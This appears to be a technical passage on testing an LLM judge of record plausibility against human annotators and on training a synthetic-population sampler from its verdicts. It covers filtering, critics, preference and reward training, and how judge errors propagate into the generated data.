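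A plausibility judge may do much better than these models did. Working out whether feedback on code is correct takes more reasoning than comparing a resident's age with an occupation, and the models all date from 2025 or earlier. But the judge will probably also return some verdicts in the wrong form. About 9.7% of these models' verdicts were missing for that reason, so the planner should decide before the test how to count a missing verdict.

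A judge's accuracy also varies with the kind of label. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge small language models' answers to factual questions. For questions about people and things that don't exist, the judge only had to decide whether the model had declined to answer or made something up. It matched the human label in all 200 of these cases that people checked.

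Other questions had real subjects, and when a model's answer didn't match the reference answer, the judge assessed whether it was still plausible. France is a plausible answer when the question asks which country a landmark is in, even if the landmark is in Spain. A person who never existed is not a plausible answer when the question asks who someone's father was. The judge's labels, which had three categories, matched the human labels on 85.8% of 120 answers, with a kappa of 0.742. The interval for this agreement is 78% to 91%, compared with 98% to 100% for the easy label, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

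Merging the three categories into plausible and not plausible gave 86.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.734. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, which is typical of a sample with similar numbers of plausible and not plausible answers. The judge called 81% of all 13,960 such answers plausible, so kappa would probably be lower in a random sample. Neither agreement nor kappa shows how many disagreements were false acceptances, which someone training on the labels would most need to know.

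### The alternative annotator test

Another person would not have agreed with every human label either, so 86% may be as good as anyone could expect. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a judge does as well as one more annotator would. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 records. With annotators called Ana, Ben and Cleo, it works like this:

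1. Leave out Ana. For each record, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge and the share who agree with Ana.
2. Give the judge a point if its share is at least as high as Ana's, and give Ana a point if hers is at least as high as the judge's. In a tie, both get a point. Suppose that 90 of 100 records are ties, the judge wins 7 and Ana wins 3. The judge's average is then 0.97 and Ana's is 0.93.
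3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Ana's average, because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Then use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's average is significantly higher than what remains. With ε = 0.1, t = (0.93 − 0.97 − 0.1) / (0.315/√100) = −4.4, well past the −1.66 that significance at the 5% level requires.
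4. Do the same for Ben and for Cleo, and adjust the three p-values for the fact that there are three tests.
5. Pass the judge if it beats at least half of the annotators.

On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one model passed with some form of prompt.

Calderon and colleagues point out that a judge can pass the basic test by always giving the most common label. This flaw matters a great deal for plausibility. If 5% of the records are implausible, a judge that accepts everything does worse than a careful annotator on only those 5%, and a deficit of 0.05 is smaller than any of the suggested allowances. Something similar happened when they tested models on rating how faithful summaries were to their source. People gave the top score 89% of the time, and Mistral 7B, a small model, did far better than the others because it was the only one that gave the top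 score about as often.

Their remedy is to weight each record by the inverse of how common its majority label is. An implausible record would count 20 times (1/0.05) and a plausible one 1.05 times (1/0.95). This gives both labels equal total weight, but the result depends heavily on a few records. The effective sample size for 100 records is only 19, calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each record. The planner would need more than 500 records for an effective sample size of 100.

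The test also requires the same people to label every record, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per record, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement among the three changes. By default, the judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. About 100 records are often enough, although yes-or-no labels need more.

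Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed, or 95 if each model used its best prompt. Every model tried on restaurant reviews passed, and none passed on persuasiveness. One set of images had known correct labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

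A pass means that the judge could replace one of these annotators, but its verdicts may still not be good enough to train on, because annotators who often accept impossible people set a low standard. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They recommend using the test only if agreement is at least 0.2. The planner still needs the TPR and FPR to know what kinds of errors the sampler will learn from.

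### Labels that come from how a record was made

If a test set is made without human labels, a judge may score well on it without assessing plausibility. For example, to avoid the expense of human labels, the planner could count every survey record as plausible and use a script to create implausible ones by giving adults' occupations to children. Nearly all of these labels would be correct. But if the survey has "Lawyer" and the script writes "lawyer", a judge could get a perfect score from the capitalization alone.

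Chen, Chen and colleagues call labels of this kind "provenance-inherited" in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026). They warn that such labels can be correct and still useless for validating a judge. In one set of pairs with inherited labels, a simple classifier that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, chose the preferred text 99.6% of the time. On four public benchmarks, the same approach was right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They have designed but not run an experiment to measure how much inherited labels inflate a judge's accuracy, so the size of the effect is unknown.

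Removing an obvious cue doesn't necessarily solve the problem. RewardBench's developers tried to keep the better answer from being longer than the worse one in their public benchmark. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. The 67% came from a benchmark of human votes, so human labels can have surface patterns too. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the score of the best surface-only classifier beside the judge's. If the two are close, the test provides little evidence about whether the judge understands the task.

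Artificial errors are still useful as a quick first check. A judge that accepts a six-year-old bus driver has failed, and finding that out doesn't take ten hours of labelling. But people should check the artificial errors first. When Dev and colleagues used a language model to make the 16 logs break a rule, reviewers had to correct 14 of them. An FPR from artificial errors also doesn't apply to the sampler, whose mistakes may be much harder to spot.

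### When people are wrong or disagree

Researchers often treat human labels as the truth without showing that the labels are reliable. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people evaluated long texts written by language models. Only about half of the papers included the evaluators' guidelines, and very few justified the sample size or reported statistical confidence. Labelling was hard in the review too. After training, its annotators agreed with the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions about what a paper reported, with a kappa of only 0.51.

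When implausible records are rare, a few human errors can badly distort the estimated FPR. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records are implausible, and an annotator correctly rejects all 50 but also rejects 2% of the 950 plausible records, or 19. A perfect judge would accept those 19, so its FPR would appear to be 28% (19 of the 69 records the annotator rejected). If three annotators made such errors independently, taking their majority vote would reduce the 19 wrong rejections to about one, and the apparent FPR to about 2%.

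A majority vote can't correct a mistake that the annotators share, such as not knowing that stepchildren count. To catch these mistakes, it helps to have another person, who hasn't seen the verdict, recheck every record that the annotators rejected and the judge accepted. That person should also recheck some records on which the judge and the annotators agreed, because otherwise every correction will favour the judge.

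Annotators sometimes disagree because the labeling instructions don't cover a case. Chen and colleagues, who study how judges respond to small edits, asked three annotators whether one sentence claimed more than another. In one batch, the edit often just added a description after a name, and the instructions didn't say whether that changed the claim. One annotator thought it did in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never did. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to drop any type of edit on which agreement was below 75%, so they dropped this one. A planner who finds such a gap can add the missing instruction and have people relabel the affected records.

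The majority can be wrong on the remaining split votes, because a plausible person only has to be possible. If two annotators reject a 25-year-old retiree and the third points out that she could have inherited money, the third is right. Annotators should write down a reason whenever they reject a record or expect others to, and discuss split votes after everyone has labelled independently. As in the judge's prompt, an explanation should count only if it relies on ordinary circumstances.

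Leaving out records with split votes would make the judge look better than it is, because those are usually the hardest records. It is better to calculate the rates twice, counting the disputed records first as plausible and then as implausible. Of the four accepted records in the earlier example that people found implausible, suppose that two were unanimous and two were split, and that four more accepted records each got one vote for implausible. Counting only the two unanimous records as implausible gives an FPR of 22%, and counting all eight gives 53%. If the planner would use the judge at 22% but not at 53%, the annotators have to settle the six disputed records before training starts.

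Sometimes annotators from different groups disagree. Those who grew up in large households may accept living arrangements that others reject. If they are a minority, a judge whose labels match the majority's can pass the test by Omar and colleagues, who suggest running it separately for each group. This requires at least three labels per record from every group.

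## Training a cheap sampler on the judge's labels

Once the judge has passed its test, the planner can have it label a larger batch of the sampler's records, say 20,000, and train the sampler on those labels. Several training methods would work. They differ in how many labels they need and in which plausible residents the trained sampler tends to leave out.

### The target distribution

Ideally, the new sampler would produce what the old one did, minus the implausible records:

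p*(x) = p₀(x) · v(x) / Z

Here p₀ is the old sampler's distribution, and v(x) is 1 if record x is plausible and 0 if it isn't. Z is the share of the old sampler's records that are plausible, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody knows v(x) for every record, so we use the judge's verdict instead, and wrong verdicts change the target distribution.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) trains language models towards this target because, of all the distributions that contain only accepted items, p* is the closest to the original. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average of log(p*(x)/p₀(x)) over items drawn from p*. The ratio p*(x)/p₀(x) is 1/Z for every accepted record, so the divergence is log(1/Z), or 0.22 if 80% of the records are plausible.

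The distribution closest to the old sampler may still match the city poorly. Suppose 20% of the sampler's residents are children, as in the city, but half of the children's records are implausible, compared with 5% of the adults'. Removing the implausible records cuts the share of children to 12% (0.10 out of 0.86). To prevent this, the planner can fix the age shares first and then remove implausible records within each age group.

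### What the sampler is able to learn

Some samplers can't reach the target even when the judge's verdicts are perfect. For example, suppose a sampler picks an age (child or adult) and an occupation (primary school pupil or lawyer) independently, with equal odds. The judge accepts only the child pupil and the adult lawyer.

| Record | Old sampler | Target | Refitted, attributes independent | Refitted, occupation drawn given age |
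|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, pupil | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Child, lawyer | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Adult, pupil | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Adult, lawyer | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Half of the accepted records describe children, and half describe pupils. A sampler that draws age and occupation independently can learn only these two shares, which it started with, so its records stay 50% implausible however often the planner repeats the process. A sampler that draws the age first and then the occupation given the age produces only plausible records, because every accepted child is a pupil and every accepted adult is a lawyer.

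Few real samplers are this crude, but one that learns only pairs of attributes can still produce implausible combinations of three. It could keep producing 25-year-old doctors who have spent six years in prison, because each pair of those facts is plausible. To check for this problem, the planner can refit the sampler on a few thousand accepted records and have the judge label some of its new output. If the judge rejects nearly as many records as before, the sampler probably needs a different structure before it needs more labels.

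### Refitting on the accepted records

The simplest method has four steps:

1. Generate 20,000 records and collect a verdict on each.
2. Discard the rejected records.
3. Fit the sampler to the rest by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the settings that make the accepted records most probable.
4. Generate new records, have the judge label a random sample, and repeat if it still rejects too many.

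With enough data, step 3 minimises the KL divergence from the target to the new sampler. This "forward" divergence becomes very large if the sampler gives almost no probability to something in the target. As Kruszewski and colleagues explain, a model trained this way tends to cover everything in the target but also to produce some bad output. The independent sampler is an extreme case, because it covers both kinds of plausible resident but half its output is implausible.

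*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) gives a recent example of the filtering step. A language model, GLM-5.2, judged 4,413 generated records of AI agents at work, and the 2,871 (65%) that met every criterion became training data. A common fault, found in 385 records, was that the record seemed unnatural or referred to its own artificial set-up. A second model, GPT-6 Sol, agreed with 91% of the verdicts in a sample of 100. This is reassuring, but it doesn't replace a test against human labels.

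### Training a critic

To build a critic, the planner trains a small classifier on most of the 20,000 labelled records and keeps the rest to test it and choose a threshold. The critic scores each new record by estimating the probability that the judge would accept it. The planner can use the records that score above the threshold as they are or refit the sampler on them.

West and colleagues used this design with human labels in their 2021 work on everyday cause and effect. They had people mark 10,000 of GPT-3's statements as acceptable or not, with one person per statement, and trained the critic on 8,000 of these labels. They then filtered all 6.5 million statements at several thresholds and trained the same small model on three of the resulting datasets. The third column below is calculated from their figures.

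| Statements kept | Acceptable to people | Share of all acceptable statements kept | Small model's output acceptable to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million (all) | 78.5% | 100% | 78.4% |
| 5.1 million | 88.4% | 88% | not trained |
| 4.4 million | 91.5% | 79% | 82.9% |
| 2.5 million | 96.4% | 47% | 87.5% |

GPT-3 scored 73.3% on the test in the last column, and a model trained on human-written statements scored 81.5%. Filtering helped, but the strictest threshold discarded more than half of the acceptable statements. Such a loss does little harm in a collection of common-sense facts, but it could remove most of the unusual residents from a synthetic city.

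West and colleagues worried that filtering for plausibility would reduce variety, so they measured variety by removing statements worded too similarly to others. To their surprise, the share that remained rose from 68% without filtering to 80% at the strictest threshold. The number that remained still fell from 4.38 million to 2.00 million, and variety of wording is only a rough guide to variety of content.

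The last column also shows that a retrained model's output is worse than its training data. When 96.4% of the training statements were acceptable, only 87.5% of the model's own were. Some of the gap may arise because the test used events written by people instead of by GPT-3. A planner who needs the lowest possible error rate should also run the critic on the new sampler's output.

Like the sampler, the critic has to represent how the two halves of a statement combine, because each half can be fine alone when the whole is wrong. For example, GPT-3 stated that a man who can't find his shirt is therefore wearing a shirt. A critic that could only add separate scores for the two halves had an average precision of 87%, compared with 94% for the full critic and 79% for random guessing.

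Scores can also serve as weights. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, a 2026 paper on choosing among a language model's solutions, uses a target that for the sampler would be

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · c(x)^α

where c(x) is the score. Setting α to 0 gives back the old distribution, and larger values favour high scores more strongly. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that if α is 1 and each score equals the true probability that the item is correct, the result is the distribution of correct items.

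Suppose the critic gives every record of a widow under 25 a score of 0.6, and 60% of these records are plausible. A threshold of 0.9 would remove all of them. Weighting each by 0.6 would give the group the right total frequency, but 40% of the records in it would still be implausible, because the critic gives plausible and implausible ones the same score.

### Few labels and a strict filter

The verifier that Kato and colleagues trained in 2026 is a critic that needed very few labels. They labelled a small model's attempts at 200 mathematics problems automatically, by comparing its answers with the known ones. The verifier was itself a language model that answered "true" or "false", and they measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its answer:

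h = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

The sum runs over every word or word fragment w that the verifier could produce. Entropy is zero when one of them has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Kato and colleagues took the attempts that the verifier marked true and kept roughly the tenth with the lowest entropy.

Most of the benefit came from training only on the attempts marked true with the most certainty. Training on all 100,000 unlabelled attempts gave 25.6% accuracy, hardly better than the untrained model's 25.2%. Training on the 34,731 attempts marked true gave 27.4%, and training on the 2,911 most certain of these gave 30.1%. On questions about images, the method reached 54.1%, compared with 52.2% for the untrained model and 54.5% after training on 2,000 labelled questions. With 1,912 test questions, each of these figures has a sampling error of about one point, so the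 image result is weaker evidence.

Filtering by the raw probability of the verifier's answer barely improved the labels. Filtering by entropy could do better only because the verifier gave some probability to words other than "true" and "false". For a critic with two outputs, both measures rank the accepted records identically, so an entropy limit is the same as a threshold on the score.

A planner should also hesitate to copy the 10% cut-off. In mathematics, training on only the clearest solutions loses nothing. But the most clearly plausible residents are nurses and teachers in their thirties, and a sampler trained only on them would stop producing 81-year-old lawyers.

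### Conditioning on the label

The methods so far discard the rejected records. The planner can instead attach the judge's label to every record, train the generator to produce a record when given a label, and then request only records labeled plausible. By Bayes' rule, p(x | plausible) = p₀(x)v(x)/Z, which is the target distribution.

West, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *NovaCOMET*, compared this method with filtering. They paid about $400 to have OpenAI models write 2.2 million items. Each item had a situation and an inference about it, and about half also had a question that the inference answered. People labelled 20,000 items, mostly from this set, as true always or often, true sometimes or probably, farfetched or never true, or invalid. The top two labels counted as plausible, so a farfetched but possible answer counted as implausible, unlike in the definition used here. A critic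 trained on these labels then scored everything. One generator trained on all the data, another on the items with a score of at least 0.99 (just over half), and a third on all the data with labels attached. People rated the output on four tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Filling a gap in a story | Inferences about dialogue | Explaining events | Everyday inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
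| All data, no labels | 0.814 | 0.864 | 0.928 | 0.847 |
| Score of at least 0.99 | 0.827 | 0.864 | 0.916 | 0.848 |
| Labels, asked for "sometimes" | 0.797 | 0.874 | 0.916 | 0.861 |
| Labels, asked for "always" | 0.787 | 0.869 | 0.918 | 0.859 |

With 100 examples per task, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so NovaCOMET's results don't show that either method helped. One possible reason is that the unfiltered data was already good.

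Conditioning is useful to the planner because the judge distinguishes COMMON residents from RARE ones, so a generator trained on those labels can produce rare residents on request. To match the target overall, the planner mixes common and rare residents in the proportions found in the labelled batch.

### Preference pairs

Asking the judge which of two records is more plausible favours typical people. The planner can avoid this by getting a yes-or-no verdict on each record separately, then pairing accepted records with rejected ones. An 81-year-old lawyer and a 34-year-old nurse are then never paired, because the judge accepted both.

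A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ( β · [ log p(x⁺)/p₀(x⁺) − log p(x⁻)/p₀(x⁻) ] )

Here x⁺ is the accepted record, x⁻ is the rejected one, and p is the sampler in training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the sampler closer to its starting point. The loss falls as the accepted record gains probability relative to the rejected one.

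Both records in a pair should share as many fields as possible, such as age and household. If the planner pairs records at random and children's records fail more often, the sampler can lower the loss by producing fewer children's records. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall while both records become less likely, in which case the probability moves to records that the judge hasn't labeled. The method also needs p(x) for each record, which a language model or a table of probabilities provides but an adversarial network doesn't.

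### The verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the sampler produces a record, receives a reward of 1 for a yes or 0 for a no, and adjusts to make rewarded records more likely. A penalty usually discourages it from moving far from the old sampler:

maximise (average reward) − β · KL(p, p₀)

Kruszewski and colleagues reproduce a proof that the best solution is p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β), rescaled to sum to 1, where r(x) is the reward. Each accepted record becomes e^(1/β) times as likely relative to each rejected one. If 80% of the old records are acceptable and β is 0.5, that factor is 7.4 and the accepted share rises to 97%. As β approaches zero, the solution approaches p*.

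A limited sampler often can't reach that solution, and reward training then makes a different compromise from refitting. It minimises the "reverse" KL divergence, which punishes output outside the target heavily but hardly punishes the absence of something inside it. The independent sampler from the earlier example shows what can happen without a penalty. If a is the probability of a child and b the probability of a pupil, the average reward is

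ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The reward starts at 0.5, where its gradient in both a and b is zero, so training does not initially push the sampler either way. But chance variation in the samples soon shifts a and b. If both drift to 0.6, the reward rises to 0.52, and further training pushes them towards 1. The sampler ends up making only child pupils or, if a and b drift the other way, only adult lawyers, so every record is plausible but half the city's population is missing.

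Kruszewski and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Their method has a setting that moves gradually from the reverse divergence to the forward one. Models trained near the reverse end were the most likely to prove a theorem in a single attempt, while those trained near the forward end proved more theorems when given 256 attempts at each.

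### Group-relative advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular form of reward training, scores each item against others produced at the same time. The sampler generates a group of G records, the judge labels them, and record i receives the advantage

(rᵢ − μ) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, μ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes records with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

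For yes-or-no rewards, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) simplifies this formula. If a share p of the group passes, each accepted record has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each rejected record has one of −√(p/(1 − p)). When six of eight records pass, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73, so each rejection has three times the effect of an acceptance.

If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the sampler nothing. The probability of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is now the sampler's true acceptance rate. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, also calculate how large a group has to be to give 95% of the learning signal that a very large group would:

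| Acceptance rate | Groups of eight that teach nothing | Group size needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 11 |
| 70% | 5.8% | 14 |
| 90% | 43% | 36 |
| 95% | 66% | 69 |

As the sampler improves, more of the verdicts are wasted. The problem is worse when prompts vary in difficulty. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, found that in one training run on school mathematics, all the answers received the same verdict in 69% of groups of four. They replaced the group comparison with a fixed +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Accuracy after training was 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for a standard group-based method.

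A sampler that generates residents without any given fields has no prompts, so the planner can treat a batch of several thousand residents as one group. The judge will almost never give all of them the same label. If the sampler fills in the other fields for a given age, each group should contain a single age so that the sampler can't earn a higher reward by generating fewer children.

### What each method costs

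The following comparison uses made-up prices of a tenth of a cent per verdict, $5 per training run and $1 for a critic to score a million records. The sampler costs nothing to run, and 80% of its original records pass. Reward training takes 1,000 updates with 512 new records in each.

| Method | Verdicts for a million accepted records | Cost of a million | Cost of ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every candidate | 1,250,000 | $1,250 | $12,500 |
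| Label 20,000, refit the sampler | 20,000 | $25 | $25 |
| Label 20,000, train a critic and filter | 20,000 | $26 | $38 |
| Use the judge's verdict as a reward | 512,000 | $517 | $517 |

Refitting costs less than judging every candidate above about 20,000 finished records. For conversations ten times as long, a verdict costs a cent, and producing a million conversations costs $12,500 by judging every candidate and $205 by refitting. Reward training is expensive because each update needs new verdicts, though a critic can supply most of them.

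When the judge checks every candidate, the only implausible records left are those it wrongly accepts. A refitted sampler adds its own mistakes, as the small model did in 2021. Testing the judge against human labels costs the same in every row, but people also need to check a refitted sampler's output.

### Rules in place of labels

A language model can also propose general rules, such as a minimum age for bus drivers, which ordinary code then applies to any number of records. Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, had models propose three kinds of rule for a table:

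- equations, such as subtotal = unit price × quantity
- inequalities, such as a delivery date no earlier than the order date
- lists of allowed values, such as the state that goes with each postcode

Code tests each rule on the whole real table and keeps the rule if at most 0.5% of the records it covers violate it. Otherwise, the model is given up to 20 of the violating records and can revise the rule, at most three times.

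Testing and revision greatly improved the lists of allowed values. When Zhao and colleagues used the rules to find errors in records that the model hadn't seen, precision and recall were both 0.97 with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 0.44 when they asked the model once and tested nothing. They then used the rules to repair the output of four types of generator on seven datasets. In the flight data, 65.9% of synthetic rows violated at least one list of allowed values before repair. None did afterward, as expected, since the code enforces the same rules that it checks. The repairs also did little damage. Prediction models trained on the repaired data scored better on four datasets and at most 0.042 worse on the other three.

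Zhao and colleagues chose repair over rejection partly because selecting records can distort the data. If a record described a ten-year-old lawyer, their method would keep the age and draw a new occupation from those of ten-year-olds in the survey, so the number of children stays correct without an extra step.

The test on real data is less suitable for plausibility. Suppose a survey includes 2,000 people over 80, of whom eight still work. A rule that everyone over 80 is retired has a violation rate of only 0.4%, so it passes the test, and the repair step then changes the 81-year-old lawyer's status to retired. And if a real kind of person is missing from the survey, no record can break a rule that excludes them. The planner could allow no violations, apart from coding errors, and ask the judge whether anyone could break each rule. There may be only a few dozen rules, so people can read them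 all, unlike 20,000 verdicts.

Rules can also be part of the sampler. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, describe a collection of 8.3 billion personas, nearly all synthetic, for testing software on simulated users. Each persona has up to 1,290 attributes. A graph with 6,999 links specifies which attributes depend on which, and the program draws each attribute after the ones it depends on, as in the sampler that draws occupation given age. It calculates the probability of a value as

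p(value | earlier attributes) ∝ prior × adjustment × mask

The prior is the value's frequency in the whole population, and the adjustment reflects the attributes already drawn. The mask is 0 for a forbidden combination and 1 otherwise. In an illustrative example, the persona lives in North America and has English as a primary language. The probability of native proficiency rises from 15% to 75%, the probability of basic proficiency falls from 30% to 3%, and the mask removes "no English". Rare combinations thus become less likely but remain possible, and a plausibility judge must likewise distinguish rare combinations from impossible ones.

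In MatrAIx, most of the links between attributes come from published statistics. A language model only suggests pairs of attributes that people may have missed, and a person accepts or rejects each suggestion. After generation, 21 more rules removed 239,310 of 10.0 billion records, or about one in 42,000. It is hard to estimate from this number how many implausible personas remain, because 1,290 attributes form more than 830,000 pairs, and the rules catch only contradictions that somebody anticipated. A judge could label a few thousand of the remaining personas to find contradictions that the rules missed.

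### Exact sampling without retraining

Refitting only approximates the target distribution, whereas rejection sampling matches it exactly by keeping the old sampler and discarding every record that fails. But rejection sampling can waste a lot of work. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) reduces the waste for language models that must follow strict rules, such as the grammar of a programming language. Adaptive rejection sampling stores the beginning of each failed item and subtracts its probability from later draws. If a record starting "age 10, lawyer" fails because nobody could fit that description, the program never starts a record that way again. The paper's version also blocks every other invalid next step it finds. In one test with database scripts, the older adaptive method still rejected more than 99% of its output after 1,000 samples, while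 the paper's version was down to between 70% and 95% after 100.

Throughout this process acceptable items keep their relative probabilities, including those the program has never produced. Refitting can lose some of these items. A type of resident who makes up one in 20,000 of the sampler's records has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 20,000. If the sampler is a table of observed combinations, refitting it on that batch sets the missing type's probability to zero, and later rounds can't restore it. A neural network may still produce that type, but because it generalises, it can also produce new implausible combinations.

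The exact method still needs a verdict from the judge on each new record. The judge must also confirm that no ending could make a stored beginning plausible. If it can't confirm this, the program can store only complete failed records, which keeps the sampling exact but saves less work.

A faster alternative, greedy constrained decoding, blocks invalid steps during generation without correcting the probabilities. Suppose a sampler makes half its residents children and, at every age, makes 90% of people lawyers and 10% pupils. The acceptable records are child pupils, at 5% of the output, and adult lawyers, at 45%. Rejection sampling preserves that ratio and yields nine adults for every child. Greedy decoding makes every child a pupil and every adult a lawyer, so half the residents are still children. Parys and colleagues treat this as a distortion, which it is if the aim is to preserve the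 model's own distribution. But a planner who took the age shares from a census and has little confidence in the sampler's occupations would prefer the greedy result.

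## How the judge's error rates determine the errors in the generated data

A generator trained on a judge's labels also learns from the incorrect ones. If it is retrained on only the records the judge accepts, the share of implausible records in its training data can be calculated from the judge's error rates and the share of implausible records before filtering. The effect of the judge's errors is harder to predict when the labels are used as a reward, because the generator's output changes as it learns.

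### The accepted set

Suppose a share g of the sampler's records are plausible. The judge correctly accepts g × TPR of all records and wrongly accepts (1 − g) × FPR, so the plausible share of the accepted set is

g × TPR / ( g × TPR + (1 − g) × FPR )

If 60% of a poor sampler's output is plausible and the judge has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.30, then out of 1,000 records the judge accepts 570 of the 600 plausible ones and 120 of the 400 implausible ones. The accepted set is therefore 82.6% plausible (570 out of 690).

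The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the number of plausible records for each implausible one:

new odds = old odds × TPR / FPR

Here the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.75, because TPR/FPR is 3.17.

When the TPR is already high, lowering the FPR helps much more than raising the TPR further. Raising the TPR from 0.95 to 1 would make the accepted set 83.3% plausible, while lowering the FPR from 0.3 to 0.15 would make it 90.5% plausible. The FPR also needs to be measured precisely. The earlier test had only 10 implausible records and put the FPR between 11% and 60%, so the accepted set could be anywhere from 70% to 93% plausible. With 100 implausible records, that range for the plausible share narrows to between 78% and 87%.

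J alone doesn't determine how well a filter works. A judge with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.05 also has a J of 0.65, but its accepting a record multiplies the odds that the record is plausible by 14. With this judge, 95.5% of accepted records are plausible, although it rejects 30% of the plausible records.

Some judges do worse than the one in the example. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers in reward training. In one study, a language model judging answers to competition mathematics problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. If a plausibility judge had those error rates and 60% of the samples were plausible, 79% of the samples it accepted would be plausible.

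### Repeated rounds

The planner can refit the sampler on the accepted set, generate more records and filter again. If the sampler reproduces each accepted set with the same records in the same proportions, the value of a second round depends on whether the judge repeats its mistakes.

If the judge's errors are independent across rounds, an implausible record accepted in the first round still has only a 30% chance of being accepted in the second. Each round multiplies the odds that an accepted record is plausible by 3.17, so the plausible share rises from 60% to 82.6% after one round, 93.8% after two, and 97.9% after three.

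If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same record, it accepts every record in the second round because it accepted them all in the first. The plausible share stays at 82.6% no matter how many rounds follow.

Most judges probably fall between these extremes. Let a(x) be the chance that the judge accepts record x. One round multiplies the record's probability by a(x), apart from rescaling, and the next round does so again. After k rounds,

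p_k(x) ∝ p₀(x) · a(x)^k

The sampler therefore concentrates on the records that the judge is most likely to accept, whether or not they are plausible. In this made-up example, the judge's average TPR and FPR on the original records are still 0.95 and 0.30.

| Kind of record | Chance of acceptance | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible, common | 100% | 54% | 78.3% | 88.1% | 91.3% | 93.1% |
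| Plausible, rare | 50% | 6% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Implausible, always accepted | 100% | 4% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Implausible, usually rejected | 22% | 36% | 11.6% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0% |
| All plausible records | | 60% | 82.6% | 90.6% | 92.6% | 93.1% |

The third round adds only two percentage points to the share of plausible records but removes almost half of the remaining rare residents. Their share of the plausible records falls from one in ten at the start to about one in 73 after three rounds.

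Extra rounds can even make the data worse. If the judge accepted every plausible record with the same 95% chance, the implausible records that it always accepts would make up a larger share of the data after each round. The plausible share would peak at 92.3% in the fourth round and fall to 84% by the twentieth.

Under these assumptions, asking the judge k times about each original record and keeping only those it accepts every time gives the same distribution as k rounds of retraining. The planner can also measure how persistent the judge's errors are by resubmitting the implausible records that people found in the accepted set. The judge would accept about 30% of them again if its errors are independent each time, 48% in the example in the table, and all of them if its verdicts never change.

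Real samplers also add mistakes of their own when they learn. The small model that West and colleagues trained in 2021 lost about 9% of the acceptable share of its training data. Suppose each refit turns a share ε of the plausible records into implausible ones, and the judge errs afresh each round. The sampler's output stops improving when the gain from filtering equals the loss from refitting, which happens at

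g = 1 − ε × TPR / J

When ε is 0.1, the output levels off at 85% plausible. Filtering that output once more, without refitting, raises this to 95%. For a sampler that learns imperfectly, a final filter may therefore increase plausibility more than another round of training would.

### Why random errors scale the reward by J

Reward training responds to the difference between the TPR and the FPR, whereas filtering responds to their ratio. Suppose the sampler receives 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. A plausible record earns TPR on average and an implausible one earns FPR, so the average over all records is

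q = FPR + J × g

Training subtracts this average from each reward to get the advantage. The average advantages are then

plausible: TPR − q = J × (1 − g)

implausible: FPR − q = −J × g

A perfect judge would give plausible records an average advantage of 1 − g and implausible ones −g, so random errors multiply both by J. With g at 0.6 and J at 0.65, the average advantage is 0.26 instead of 0.40 for a plausible record and −0.39 instead of −0.60 for an implausible one. Training still favors plausible records, but only 65% as strongly.

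This result holds only if the chance of a wrong verdict depends solely on whether the record is plausible, the error rates stay constant during training, and the group is large enough for its average to be accurate. Training also must not divide the advantages by the standard deviation or limit the size of each update.

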